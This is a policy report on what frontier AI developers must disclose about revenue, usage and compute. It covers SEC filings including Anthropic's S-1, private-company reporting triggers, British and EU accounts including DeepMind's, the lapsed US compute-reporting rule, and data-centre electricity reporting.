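Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $50 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, and most investors would want to know. Now suppose there is a 2 percent chance that its model helps someone do $50 billion of damage to other people, of which the company would probably pay only $100 million. The expected harm to the public is also $1 billion, but the expected cost to shareholders is $2 million, which is trivial for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. In practice, the developer would also lose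 customers and face new regulation after a disaster on that scale, so shareholders would care more than this calculation suggests, though they would still have no reason to care about the full harm.

The materiality standard could still require Anthropic to disclose more about usage than its filing does. In a memo on businesses that buy AI, the law firm Troutman advised that usage figures managers already track, such as token consumption, may be key performance indicators that a company has to disclose. This reasoning seems at least as strong for Anthropic, which sells tokens and whose managers must track token volumes closely because customers' bills depend on them.

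### The missing figures

Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a research project on AI disclosure, published their critique of the filing the day after the amendment. They wanted the SEC to use its power to request more information, partly because other AI companies preparing to list would treat Anthropic's filing as a model. They identified gaps in the information about Anthropic's use of compute and tokens and its dealings with the cloud companies.

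Token volumes would be useful to both investors and safety overseers. Revenue is a poor substitute for usage when prices are changing, and Nolan reported that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. If a developer halved its prices and its revenue still grew by 47 percent, its customers would be using almost three times as many tokens. Investors would learn from the token count that demand was strong while prices were falling, and overseers would learn that almost three times as much model output was reaching the world.

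Token counts are comparable only if companies define a token the same way, because different models split the same text into different numbers of pieces. Strauss and O'Reilly therefore asked for a common definition, comparing it to the standard units that oil and gas producers use in reports to the SEC.

Revenue and cost per token mainly serve investors, who could use them to see whether Anthropic makes money on each sale or is keeping prices low to grow. A safety regulator could do without them if it had token volumes. Anthropic also has a stronger commercial reason to keep them private than it does for volumes, since a large customer that knew the cost of a token would know how far it could push the price down.

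Investors and overseers have different reasons to want to know how much contracted compute suppliers have delivered and how much is in use. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of its near-term costs are fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly compared it to an airline that must pay for its leased planes whether or not the seats are full. Investors therefore want to know how much of the capacity is being used. Overseers want to know what it is being used for, which Strauss and O'Reilly's request would not reveal. Semafor came closer to what overseers need when it asked for the share of compute in use at any time and its purpose, such as training, serving customers or internal experiments.

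Payments to and from each cloud partner matter mainly to investors. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic disclosed large commitments to individual suppliers, including at least $110 billion to Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, but it did not disclose how much it was paying each cloud company or how much it earned through each. Without those figures, investors can't tell how much of a supplier's money comes back to it as sales.

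Regulators have a narrower use for this information. If nearly half of a developer's sales go through other companies, a regulator investigating an outage or a case of misuse needs to know which of them handles the most traffic. Usage by partner would show this better than payments. Strauss and O'Reilly also noted that Anthropic had not yet filed the compute contracts it has with these companies, although SEC rules require a company to file contracts on which its business substantially depends. They think existing rules could largely close this gap, while the token and compute figures would need new standards written for the AI industry.

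Even complete figures would give ordinary shareholders little control over how Anthropic behaves. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, so other shareholders cannot outvote them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, selects four of the seven directors. Shareholders who dislike what they read can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

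### AI inside a larger company

Anthropic's filing is informative largely because its accounts cover little besides AI. A diversified company reports separate results for its main lines of business, called segments. American accounting rules base the segments on how top managers divide the business when they review results and allocate money. A company must generally report a segment separately once that segment accounts for at least 10 percent of the combined revenue, profit or loss, or assets of all segments.

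Alphabet had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025. If it ran its AI work as a single unit, that unit could have had nearly $40 billion in revenue before the revenue test required separate figures, more than eight times Anthropic's revenue that year. The tests for losses and assets might have required them sooner. But Alphabet does not organise its AI work that way. The segments in its 2024 annual report were Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures. Google Services included subscriptions to the Gemini app, and Google Cloud included sales of Gemini models to businesses. The cost of developing its general AI models was in a separate category for company-wide activities, so no line in the accounts combined the revenue and the costs.

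Materiality makes the difference larger. A $500 million rise in the cost of running a model would be important for Anthropic but negligible for Alphabet, so Anthropic might have to explain it and Alphabet could leave it out. Overseers would get much less information from Google than from Anthropic even if the two companies' models were equally capable and risky. Both companies could be following the same rules correctly, so the gap would not show that Google was being secretive.

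### Efforts to extend the rules

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance that would ask companies to define what they mean by artificial intelligence, describe how their boards oversee it and, where material, report how it affects their internal operations and customers. Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that separate AI requirements were unnecessary because existing rules already require companies to disclose AI's material effects.

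Peirce's objection is persuasive for most companies. Nearly every large business now uses AI somewhere, and a general duty to describe it would probably produce pages of standard text. The objection is weaker for the few companies that develop frontier models. Under existing rules, Anthropic gave detailed accounts but no count of the product it sells. A short list of required figures for those developers would avoid most of the problem that worried Peirce, but the committee did not propose one.

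The SEC has instead focused on enforcing its existing rules. In October 2026 its enforcement chief said that staff were looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. This makes companies more careful about what they publish and may discourage exaggeration, but it does not require a developer to publish token volumes or to count them the same way its competitors do.

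### The AUDIT AI Act

On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill to extend the disclosure rules. The Advancing Uniform Disclosure of Investments and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence (AUDIT AI) Act would give the SEC 180 days to write new ones, according to Faisal (2026), in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*.

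Its first provision would require public companies outside the financial sector to identify the joint ventures, separate investment vehicles and other arrangements, including leases and guarantees, through which they pay for AI infrastructure. According to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026), the SEC could also require details of ownership, debt and major trading partners. Senator Mark Warner, one of the sponsors, was worried about circular deals in which a company finances its own customers. The provision could fill some of the gaps that Strauss and O'Reilly found in Anthropic's dealings with cloud companies. An overseer might also learn who owns a particular data center, but not how its chips are being used.

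The bill would also require companies to disclose whether they have an AI governance policy and a board committee for AI, and to explain why if they do not. A company with a policy would have to publish it. Companies could name a committee that already oversees AI, so many could comply without changing anything. The requirement might be more useful at a large company that has recently started using AI than at a frontier developer, which already publishes safety policies.

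Companies with significant exposure to AI would add a standard risk section to their annual reports. It would cover reliance on other companies' models, concentration among computing suppliers, changes in the cost of training and running models, legal liability over data, and dependence on foreign frontier models. Standard headings, which Strauss and colleagues had proposed in 2025, would make it easier to see when many companies depend on the same model or supplier. All five categories describe risks to a business. They don't include misuse of a model by its customers or loss of control over a model.

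The provision closest to mandatory scale reporting would only have the SEC study whether current accounting adequately captures AI research, infrastructure and revenue, including whether companies should report AI revenue and capital spending separately. A rule requiring separate reporting would directly address the problem at Alphabet, but a study could take a long time and recommend nothing. The remaining provision would have the SEC report every year on how automated investment strategies affect securities prices, which has little to do with AI developers.

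None of these provisions would require a count of users, tokens or chips. The bill applies to public companies, so it would not cover OpenAI until that company lists or otherwise has to file. It is also unlikely to pass soon. The draft the senators released had no bill number, and Warner said he would prioritize AI safety legislation in the final weeks of the session. When the current Congress ends in early January 2027, any bills that have not passed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

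## Private companies and the duty to publish accounts

In November 2026, OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $50 billion and was not required to disclose its accounts to the American public. A company in the United States must file regular accounts with the SEC if it lists on a stock exchange, sells securities to the public in a registered offering, or has enough shareholders. None of these tests depends on how much it earns, its valuation or how many people use its products.

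### How section 12(g) counts shareholders

The shareholder test is in section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The original version required a company to register its shares once it had more than $1 million in assets and at least 500 people held its shares, according to a 2014 SEC proposal. The SEC later raised the asset figure to $10 million by rule.

Congress changed the test in 2012 through the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act. A company with more than $10 million in assets now has to register only if it has at least 2,000 holders, or at least 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are institutions and people the law presumes can look after themselves, mostly because they earn more than $200,000 a year or own more than $1 million besides their home. Every frontier developer has far more than $10 million in assets, so only the number of holders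 matters. A company that meets the test has 120 days from the end of its financial year to register, according to the SEC's final rule of 2016.

That number can be much smaller than the number of people with money in the company, because the law counts "holders of record", meaning the names on the company's list. Ward and Smith's *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers*, a law firm's guide, notes that a broker holding shares for many clients may appear on the list as a single holder. A special purpose vehicle, a company that pools many investors' money to buy one stake, also counts once. An SEC rule requires a company to count the people behind such an arrangement if it knows that the main purpose is to avoid registration, but that purpose is difficult to prove because investors have other reasons to pool their money.

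The JOBS Act also removed most employees from the count. A company no longer has to count employees because of shares they received as pay in transactions exempt from registration, and SEC rules protect a company that reasonably believed the exemption applied. This was a large change for technology companies, which pay many of their staff partly in shares.

The table below applies the rules to an invented company whose outside investors are all accredited. The last column shows the effect of changing only one rule, so that everyone behind a pooled vehicle is counted, as Strauss and colleagues proposed in 2025.

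| | People | Counted before 2012 | Counted now | Counted if vehicles are opened up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Wealthy people holding shares directly | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Wealthy people in 20 pooled vehicles | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Employees paid in shares | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7,750 | 5,770 | 770 | 2,750 |
| Must it report? | | Yes | No | Yes |

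The company has 7,750 owners in any ordinary sense, but only 770 for the purposes of section 12(g).

The old rule forced Google and Facebook to publish accounts, not to go public, as Strauss and colleagues wrote that it did. Google had passed 500 holders by the end of 2003, largely because it paid its staff in shares, so it would have had to start reporting in 2004 even if it had not chosen to list that year. A company can register under section 12(g) without selling a share or joining an exchange. It files a registration form and then the same annual and quarterly reports as a listed company, with accounts and risk warnings like those Anthropic has published. Executives who dislike the pressure of a daily share price could report without listing. Once the reports are public, there is less reason to stay unlisted, which may be why the duty to report is so often confused with a duty to list.

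The duty to publish accounts can also end. A company can generally stop reporting once it has fewer than 300 holders of record and is no longer listed on any exchange, as Twitter did after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. SpaceX and Anthropic publish accounts now, but they may not always do so.

### Two ways to change the trigger

Moini (2026) argues in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that section 12(g) uses the number of shareholders as a rough measure of a company's influence, and that this measure no longer works. A company can have 200 institutional investors, a valuation of $500 billion and a million business customers and still fall below the shareholder threshold. She would add triggers based on size, such as valuation, capital raised, revenue or number of employees. Companies covered by these triggers would file the existing SEC reports, with no new categories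 of disclosure.

Moini accepts that large private companies are normal in America. Cargill, Koch Industries and Mars publish little, without obvious harm to the country. She thinks AI developers are different because so many other businesses rely on their models for daily work. In June 2025, an outage of about 12 hours at OpenAI took down ChatGPT and the service that outside software uses to reach its models, which broke customer-service tools at other firms. Such dependence is a good reason to want to know about a developer's outages, suppliers and financial health, but a weaker reason to want a full set of accounts, since a profitable company's servers can fail too. Moini also says that securities law is the wrong tool for regulating AI safety.

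The idea of a size trigger is older than the AI boom. Donald Langevoort and Robert Thompson argued in *"Publicness" in Contemporary Securities Regulation after the JOBS Act* (2013) that the law had always treated companies as public partly because of their power in society, as well as to meet investors' needs. Ann Lipton went further in *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), arguing that employees, customers and local communities had come to rely on information that companies produced for shareholders, and lost it when companies stayed private. She wanted lawmakers to design disclosure openly for those groups. Her approach suits AI oversight better than Moini's because she does not assume that the information investors need will also serve everyone else.

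Moini's change would probably need a new statute, though she thinks it would not. The Act sets the number of holders and the asset test, so a revenue or user trigger would very likely need a vote in Congress. The SEC has more freedom over the definition of a holder of record, which the Act allows it to set by rule.

Strauss and colleagues would instead undo much of the 2012 change. They would count the people behind pooled vehicles, narrow the exclusion of employee shares, and limit fundraising under Regulation D, the SEC exemption that lets companies raise unlimited sums privately from accredited investors. A company would have to register once it had raised $1 billion over its lifetime or had 250 shareholders. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised more than $50 billion in venture capital between them in 2025, so under this limit all three would have had to register long ago. The SEC could probably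 make part of the change itself, since it wrote Regulation D.

The fundraising limit is the strongest part of that proposal, because a company cannot easily build a frontier model without a great deal of money. The limit would also need to cover money from foreign investors, since share sales to them can fall under a different exemption. The shareholder limit is weaker, even at the old level of 500, because a company decides how many investors to admit and can forbid them to resell. A developer with a few very rich backers could therefore stay under almost any shareholder limit.

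A revenue trigger is harder to avoid and closer to what an overseer cares about. Revenue is probably the best size measure, provided that the law specifies gross revenue, because valuation depends on what a handful of investors paid in the last funding round and user counts vary with the definition of a user. But a general revenue trigger would also cover Cargill and Koch, which are not AI companies and would lobby hard against it. Congress could avoid that fight by limiting the duty to frontier developers, though the rule would then look more like AI regulation than securities law.

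Part of the argument is now out of date. Moini counted SpaceX among the private companies and Anthropic among the silent ones. By December 2026 OpenAI was the main American developer that either proposal would affect, and it expected to go public within months. A new trigger for publishing accounts would still cover developers that grow large later and stop a company from returning to secrecy after a buyout.

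### What British and European companies file

In Britain and the European Union, the duty to publish accounts depends first on a company's legal form. The owners of a limited company can lose what they put in, but creditors cannot normally pursue them for the company's remaining debts. In return, the company has to put accounts on a public register, however many shareholders it has. Britain largely exempts unlimited companies, whose owners are liable for all the company's debts.

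Larger companies must publish more. A small British company can publish a balance sheet without showing its profits and usually needs no audit. EU law treats a company as large if it exceeds two of three limits: €25 million in assets, €50 million in revenue and 250 employees. Large companies must publish full, audited accounts. Any developer able to train a frontier model would exceed those limits, so if OpenAI's parent company were British, it would have to publish accounts for the whole group.

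The accounts would arrive late. A private British company has nine months after its year-end to file, as the deadlines in Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* show, whereas an American reporting company of any size publishes quarterly figures within about six weeks. Nine-month-old accounts would badly understate the size of a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

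OpenAI's parent company is American, and only its local subsidiaries file accounts in Europe. The British subsidiary's accounts are detailed, but not about the things that matter most for this report. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 employees, who cost £258 million, including £168 million in share awards. Its turnover rose from £79.2 million to £293 million.

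That turnover is not the same as OpenAI's British sales. The subsidiary carries out research and charges it to its parent, and it attributed the higher turnover to growth in its own research, sales and marketing. Turnover was also only 11 percent above administrative expenses of £264.1 million, which is roughly what we would expect if the parent were covering the subsidiary's costs and adding a margin. If so, turnover could rise because OpenAI hired more researchers in London, and could stay the same even if its number of British customers doubled.

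The accounts of a subsidiary that does make the group's sales can reveal just as little about AI. Google's Irish company, which sells its advertising across Europe, had turnover of €95.1 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (2026). Google's AI models help run that advertising and write some of the answers in its search engine, but the total cannot show how much of the turnover depends on them.

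### Google DeepMind's accounts for 2024

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is the best test of the European system because its British company is one of the few frontier research operations that must file their own accounts. Ernst & Young gave a clean audit opinion on DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. The main figures are below, rounded to the nearest million pounds. Other expenses are total expenses minus staff costs.

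| £ million | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 1,527 | 1,325 |
| Administration expenses | 1,391 | 1,114 |
| Staff and related costs | 826 | 1,012 |
| Other expenses | 564 | 102 |
| Operating profit | 136 | 217 |

DeepMind's turnover rose by 41 percent in 2023, from the £1,081 million it reported for 2022, then fell by 13 percent in 2024. The fall makes the company look as if it shrank, even though its spending on staff rose by 22 percent in 2024 and Google was putting Gemini into more of its products.

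DeepMind's only customers are other companies in the Alphabet group, which pay it for research under internal agreements at a price that includes a margin. When its costs fall, its turnover tends to fall, whatever is happening to the models it develops. The directors attributed the fall in expenses to lower charges from elsewhere in the group. Staff charges rose, so the reduction must have come from the other expenses, which fell by more than four-fifths.

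The accounts do not itemise those other expenses. Computing power is an obvious candidate, since Google could have stopped billing DeepMind for it and charged another company in the group instead. If so, an overseer who used DeepMind's expenses to track the scale of Google's AI research would have recorded a sharp decline even if the research had not shrunk.

DeepMind's turnover exceeded its administration expenses by about 10 percent in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024, and this wider margin is the main reason profit rose while sales fell. The margin depends on Alphabet's policy for transfer prices, the prices that one part of a group charges another, so its growth doesn't show that customers valued the product more. Tax authorities expect transfer prices to resemble those between unrelated companies, but DeepMind has no outside buyer whose payments could be used for comparison. The auditor reviewed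 the policy and checked samples of the charges against it. The £1,325 million is therefore a reliable record of what Alphabet companies paid DeepMind, but not of what Gemini earned.

DeepMind's accounts also omit several other facts that an overseer would want. Other Alphabet companies employ all of DeepMind's staff, so the accounts contain no headcount. DeepMind left out the breakdown of its turnover, citing British company regulations that allow directors to withhold it if they believe publication would seriously harm the company. A separate exemption for wholly owned subsidiaries let it omit details of its dealings with the rest of the group, so readers cannot see which Alphabet companies paid for the research.

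DeepMind's accounts disclose almost nothing about compute. The company owned information technology that had originally cost £709,000 and was now valued at zero. Large British companies must also report their energy use, and DeepMind reported 7.4 million kilowatt-hours for the year, including heating. That is an average of about 0.84 megawatts, enough for a few office buildings. The computing capacity in Anthropic's long-term contracts is 3.5 gigawatts, roughly 4,000 times as much. DeepMind's figure covers only operations it controls, which evidently exclude the data centers that train Gemini.

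A separate British rule requires large companies to report twice a year how quickly they pay their suppliers. DeepMind's entry in *Published reports* (2026), the government's register of those filings, shows that it paid about £15 million on invoices in the first half of 2026. At that rate it would pay about £30 million a year, compared with expenses of more than £1 billion in 2024. The years differ, but the comparison suggests that nearly all of DeepMind's costs still come from inside Alphabet.

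The audit gives good reason to think these figures are accurate. But Britain requires accounts from a legal entity, and what they show depends on which entity Alphabet chooses to employ the researchers, own the chips and sell the product. Group accounts solve this problem for a standalone developer by cancelling out internal sales, but DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose group accounts mix AI with everything else. A reporting rule would have to define the AI activity it covers and require figures for that activity across every subsidiary.

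### What happened when private firms had to publish

Europe's rules have given economists plenty of material for studying whether compulsory accounts do any good. Michael Minnis and Nemit Shroff set out the theory in *Why Regulate Private Firm Disclosure and Auditing?* (2017). Banks and investors don't need a law, because they can refuse to fund a private company until they have seen its books. The case for a law depends on people without that bargaining power, such as small suppliers and entrepreneurs deciding whether to enter the market. The company bears the cost of publishing but ignores the benefit to these people, so it may publish less than would be best for the economy as a whole. Members of the public exposed to an AI model are in the same position, because they cannot demand its developer's figures before they are exposed.

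Matthias Breuer tested how reporting rules affect whole industries in *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation?* (2021). Firms that publish accounts are larger than firms that do not, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. Breuer instead used the size thresholds above which countries require full accounts. If one country sets the threshold at 50 employees and another at 100, the difference hardly matters in an industry of tiny restaurants, but it matters a lot in one where many firms have 70 employees. For each industry, he applied every country's thresholds to the same standard distribution of firm sizes. This gave him a measure of the share of firms each country's law would cover that did not depend on how local firms had responded to the law. He then compared industries with high and low coverage.

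He found that requiring more firms to publish their accounts increased competition and spread ownership more widely, but he did not find a clear gain in productivity. Requiring more firms to have an audit mainly added a fixed cost, which burdens small firms most.

The results for innovation are less encouraging. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019), by Breuer, Christian Leuz and Steven Vanhaverbeke, uses the same kind of thresholds and a change in German enforcement. German limited companies had long been required to publish accounts, but no more than about a tenth did. In 2007 the authorities began fining companies that failed to file, starting at €2,500, and most companies soon published. The legal requirement had barely changed for these firms, so the reform is close to an experiment on the effects of publication itself.

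Firms that had to publish accounts innovated less. The researchers concluded that rivals could use the accounts to see which activities were profitable, and that this reduced the reward for starting them. Other firms in the industry gained information, but not enough to make up for the loss, and innovation became more concentrated in a few large firms. This is direct evidence for the objection that disclosure helps competitors and harms the company that discloses.

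Some private firms also appear to avoid publishing their accounts when they can. In *Size Management by European Private Firms to Minimize Proprietary Costs of Disclosure* (2018), Darren Bernard, David Burgstahler and Devrimi Kaya found more firms just below the size limits above which they must publish more than there would be if firms ignored those limits. This suggests that some firms hold down their reported size, or their real growth, to avoid publishing more. More recently, in a randomised experiment reported in *Financial Transparency of Private Firms*, Joachim Gassen and Maximilian Muhn wrote to small German firms to tell them that they could restrict access to their accounts. The firms that received a letter were more likely to do so, which implies that some had been publishing only because they did not know they had a choice.

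### Would rivals learn too much from OpenAI?

These studies mostly compare firms with dozens or hundreds of employees, and their results are averages across very large numbers of firms. A rule for frontier developers would cover perhaps half a dozen companies, each with billions in revenue, so some of the findings apply better than others.

The fixed cost that Breuer found hardly matters for companies this large. If preparing public accounts cost OpenAI $50 million a year, a high guess, that would be 0.1 percent of its annualized revenue. The benefit to competition would probably be small too. European entrepreneurs could learn from published accounts that a little-known local trade was profitable, whereas it is already widely known that there is money to be made in AI. New developers stay out mainly because they cannot afford the chips.

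The effect on innovation should also be weaker. A small manufacturer with one new product may reveal that product's margin when it publishes its profits. OpenAI's accounts would combine subscriptions, business sales and several generations of models, and would not show how it trains its models. Rivals would learn roughly how it divides its money between research and serving customers, but they could not copy a model from that. More detailed figures, such as cost per token, would be riskier to publish.

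The objection is strongest for financially weak companies. Darren Bernard's earlier study of the German reform, *Is the Risk of Product Market Predation a Cost of Disclosure?* (2016), found that firms short of money were especially likely to withhold their accounts. This fits a fear that stronger rivals would cut prices if they could see how little a company had left. OpenAI has reason to share that fear. Ingham cited projections that it will burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, and it competes with Google, which can pay for AI out of advertising profits. Detailed accounts would help Google judge how long a price war would need to last.

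Even so, rivals already know a good deal from leaks, and OpenAI has shown its figures to many investors. OpenAI can also read Anthropic's accounts every quarter, while Anthropic has to rely on the press for OpenAI's. A duty to publish that covered both companies would remove OpenAI's advantage. Limiting the duty to listed companies gives developers another reason to stay private.

Total revenue, compute and usage therefore seem safe enough to publish, and the European evidence gives little support for keeping them secret at companies this large. It also gives almost no support for the claim that publishing them would make AI safer, because the researchers measured competition, productivity and innovation and did not look at whether a regulator used the accounts to prevent harm.

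The finding on thresholds applies differently to frontier AI developers. A developer growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2026 would pass almost any revenue threshold within months, and holding back sales to stay under it would cost far more than complying. Moving sales, staff or chips to another subsidiary is much cheaper. Lawmakers could prevent this kind of avoidance by applying the threshold to the whole corporate group and by counting compute that a developer uses as well as compute it owns.

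## The American compute-reporting rule and data-centre reporting

Company accounts show compute in dollars, if at all. The US government has tried only once to collect it regularly in physical units. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which required the Commerce Department to make developers report on their most powerful models and to make owners of large computing clusters report on their machines. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had set up regular reports.

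### The survey of January 2024

Commerce began with a one-off compulsory survey on January 26, 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent the survey to companies it believed were developing or planning powerful models. By October 2024, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), companies had reported their plans to train such models, the large clusters they had and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

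The department named no companies and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the answers were accurate or whether they changed any official's decision.

### Quarterly reports

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have made the reports quarterly. A company would have had to email the Bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above a set size, or planned to within six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop.

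The questions had to cover training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security. The order had also required reporting of each cluster's location and total computing power. The rule's list of topics omitted both, although the Bureau could have added them.

Users and revenue were not on the list either. But the Bureau already surveys other industries under the same legal power, and most of those surveys collect data on financial performance and production, according to the Federal Register notice. The Bureau could probably have asked AI developers for their revenue without a new law. The existing law would have forbidden publishing the answers unless the president decided that keeping them secret would harm national defense.

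### What 10^26 operations means

The threshold for a training run was 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $139 million. A developer with 25,000 of the same chips would need 116 days but would still cross the threshold, because it is set in total computation. In 2024 the Bureau thought that all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold.

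AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which the rule counted as two operations. Had the rule not specified this, a developer could have counted each multiplication and addition together as one operation, treated a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 0.8 × 10^26, and avoided the duty to report.

The rule also did not say clearly whether to add together the compute used in different stages of training. Developers usually train a model in stages, and the rule's definition of training included both the first stage and later fine-tuning. If the first stage used 7 × 10^25 operations and the later ones used 5 × 10^25, the total would exceed the threshold but neither part would. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, complained that the definition of a training run was unclear and asked for consistent guidance on measuring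 compute. A clearer definition and consistent guidance would have made the reports more useful.

### The threshold for clusters

Clusters had a separate threshold based on speed. An owner had to report any group of machines that had a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and was connected by network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. If the chips in the example have a maximum of 10^15 operations a second, a cluster would need just over 100,000 of them to qualify.

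The two thresholds would therefore have applied to different companies. The developer with 25,000 chips would have reported its 116-day training run but not its cluster. A cloud company with 150,000 chips would have reported its cluster even if it only rented the chips out.

*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, notes that the order's original definition covered only machines in a single data center with links above 100 gigabits a second. The proposed rule dropped the single-site condition, so a developer could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two well-connected buildings. But the rule did not specify how precise the calculations had to be. Many AI chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, so 50,000 chips might have been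 enough to trigger reporting if speed was measured that way.

Neither threshold would have shown how much compute a developer used to serve customers or to run its own models as automated researchers. The training threshold did not cover those activities at any scale, because they are not training, and the cluster threshold was based on a cluster's computing capacity, regardless of how it was used.

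### A Korean War law

The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War to help the government secure military supplies. The Act lets the president demand information needed to enforce it, including information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Bureau argued that the armed forces would increasingly depend on AI models, so the government needed to know which companies could build them and whether the models were reliable and secure.

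Critics called this a misuse of emergency powers. At a hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the Act was meant for wartime procurement. She answered with other examples of its use, including for semiconductors, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, also objected that the reports would continue indefinitely.

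Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, made the fullest legal case against Biden's order. She accepted that the Act's wording on information is broad, but argued that the president can use the power only for the Act's purposes. Past presidents had used the Act to obtain physical goods, such as minerals and ventilators, while Biden's order was partly about discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. She thought courts would want a clear connection between the reports and national defense, and might doubt that Congress had meant to give the president a decision of such economic importance.

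Her argument is stronger against the order's general aims than against the rule, which tied each group of questions to defense. A count of the companies able to train advanced models also closely resembles the industry studies that the Act mentions. The critics' best point is probably that a quarterly duty with no end date resembles regulation more than a study. Even Mehra thought courts would probably accept an order requiring AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries.

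The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, which would have removed most of the doubt about their legal basis. Congress did not, and Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

### Cost, timing and secrecy

The Bureau estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said this was far too low, because the work would involve engineers, safety testers, lawyers and sales forecasters. They may have been right, but even if the true figure were ten times higher and each hour cost $200, a company would spend about $670,000 a year, less than half a percent of the cost of the training run above.

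The Chamber wanted annual reports, and CCIA would have accepted two a year. Annual reports would have seriously weakened the rule, because companies had to describe their plans for only the next six months. A developer that reported in January could have planned, started and finished a 29-day run in the autumn before the government heard of it. Some supporters thought even quarterly reports were too slow. Chaudhry wanted companies to report unexpected dangerous abilities within a week of finding them.

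Both sides wanted companies to submit the reports more securely. CCIA objected to sending sensitive information by email, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing system. The trade groups also wanted the rule to say explicitly that nobody could obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests. The Bureau could have made both changes without losing any information.

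A more basic objection was that compute is a poor measure of risk. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) recommended thresholds based on a model's performance instead. But performance can only be tested once a model exists, whereas developers must estimate the compute they need before they start. A rule meant to give advance notice therefore has to rely on something like compute, and the government can use test results later.

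The same group worried about open-source projects, in which many volunteers contribute and nobody clearly owns the model. Few such projects could have spent $139 million on a training run, so the rule would mostly have affected large companies that release the weights of models they clearly own.

### What remains in 2026

Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the proposed rule, and AGORA still lists it as a proposal. No federal agency appears to receive regular compute reports from AI developers in 2026. State laws and pending federal bills on safety transparency mostly require information other than compute.

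Executive Order 14409, a new order on advanced AI that Trump signed in June 2026, relies on voluntary cooperation. According to Defense One (2026), it encourages developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, and forbids agencies to require licenses. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the disclosures as coming before a model's public release. A model kept for internal use would have no release date to set the deadline.

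A future president could order another survey without reissuing Biden's executive order, because the Defense Production Act itself grants the power. But Congress has to keep renewing the Act, and the extension that Lawfare described ran only through September 2026.

### Electricity as a substitute

Without compute reports, the closest physical measure is electricity, which a utility usually meters independently of the developer. But in most places the public doesn't see those readings, and some sites generate their own power. According to ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, xAI ran 20 gas turbines without permits at its Colossus site in Tennessee, and this became known only after campaigners paid for flights over it.

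ARI, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, to set a standard method for data centers to report their power use. Operators would report electricity used for computing separately from electricity used for cooling and other purposes. The agency would publish only anonymized figures. That would suit grid planners, who mainly need to predict demand, but the public would learn nothing about any particular developer.

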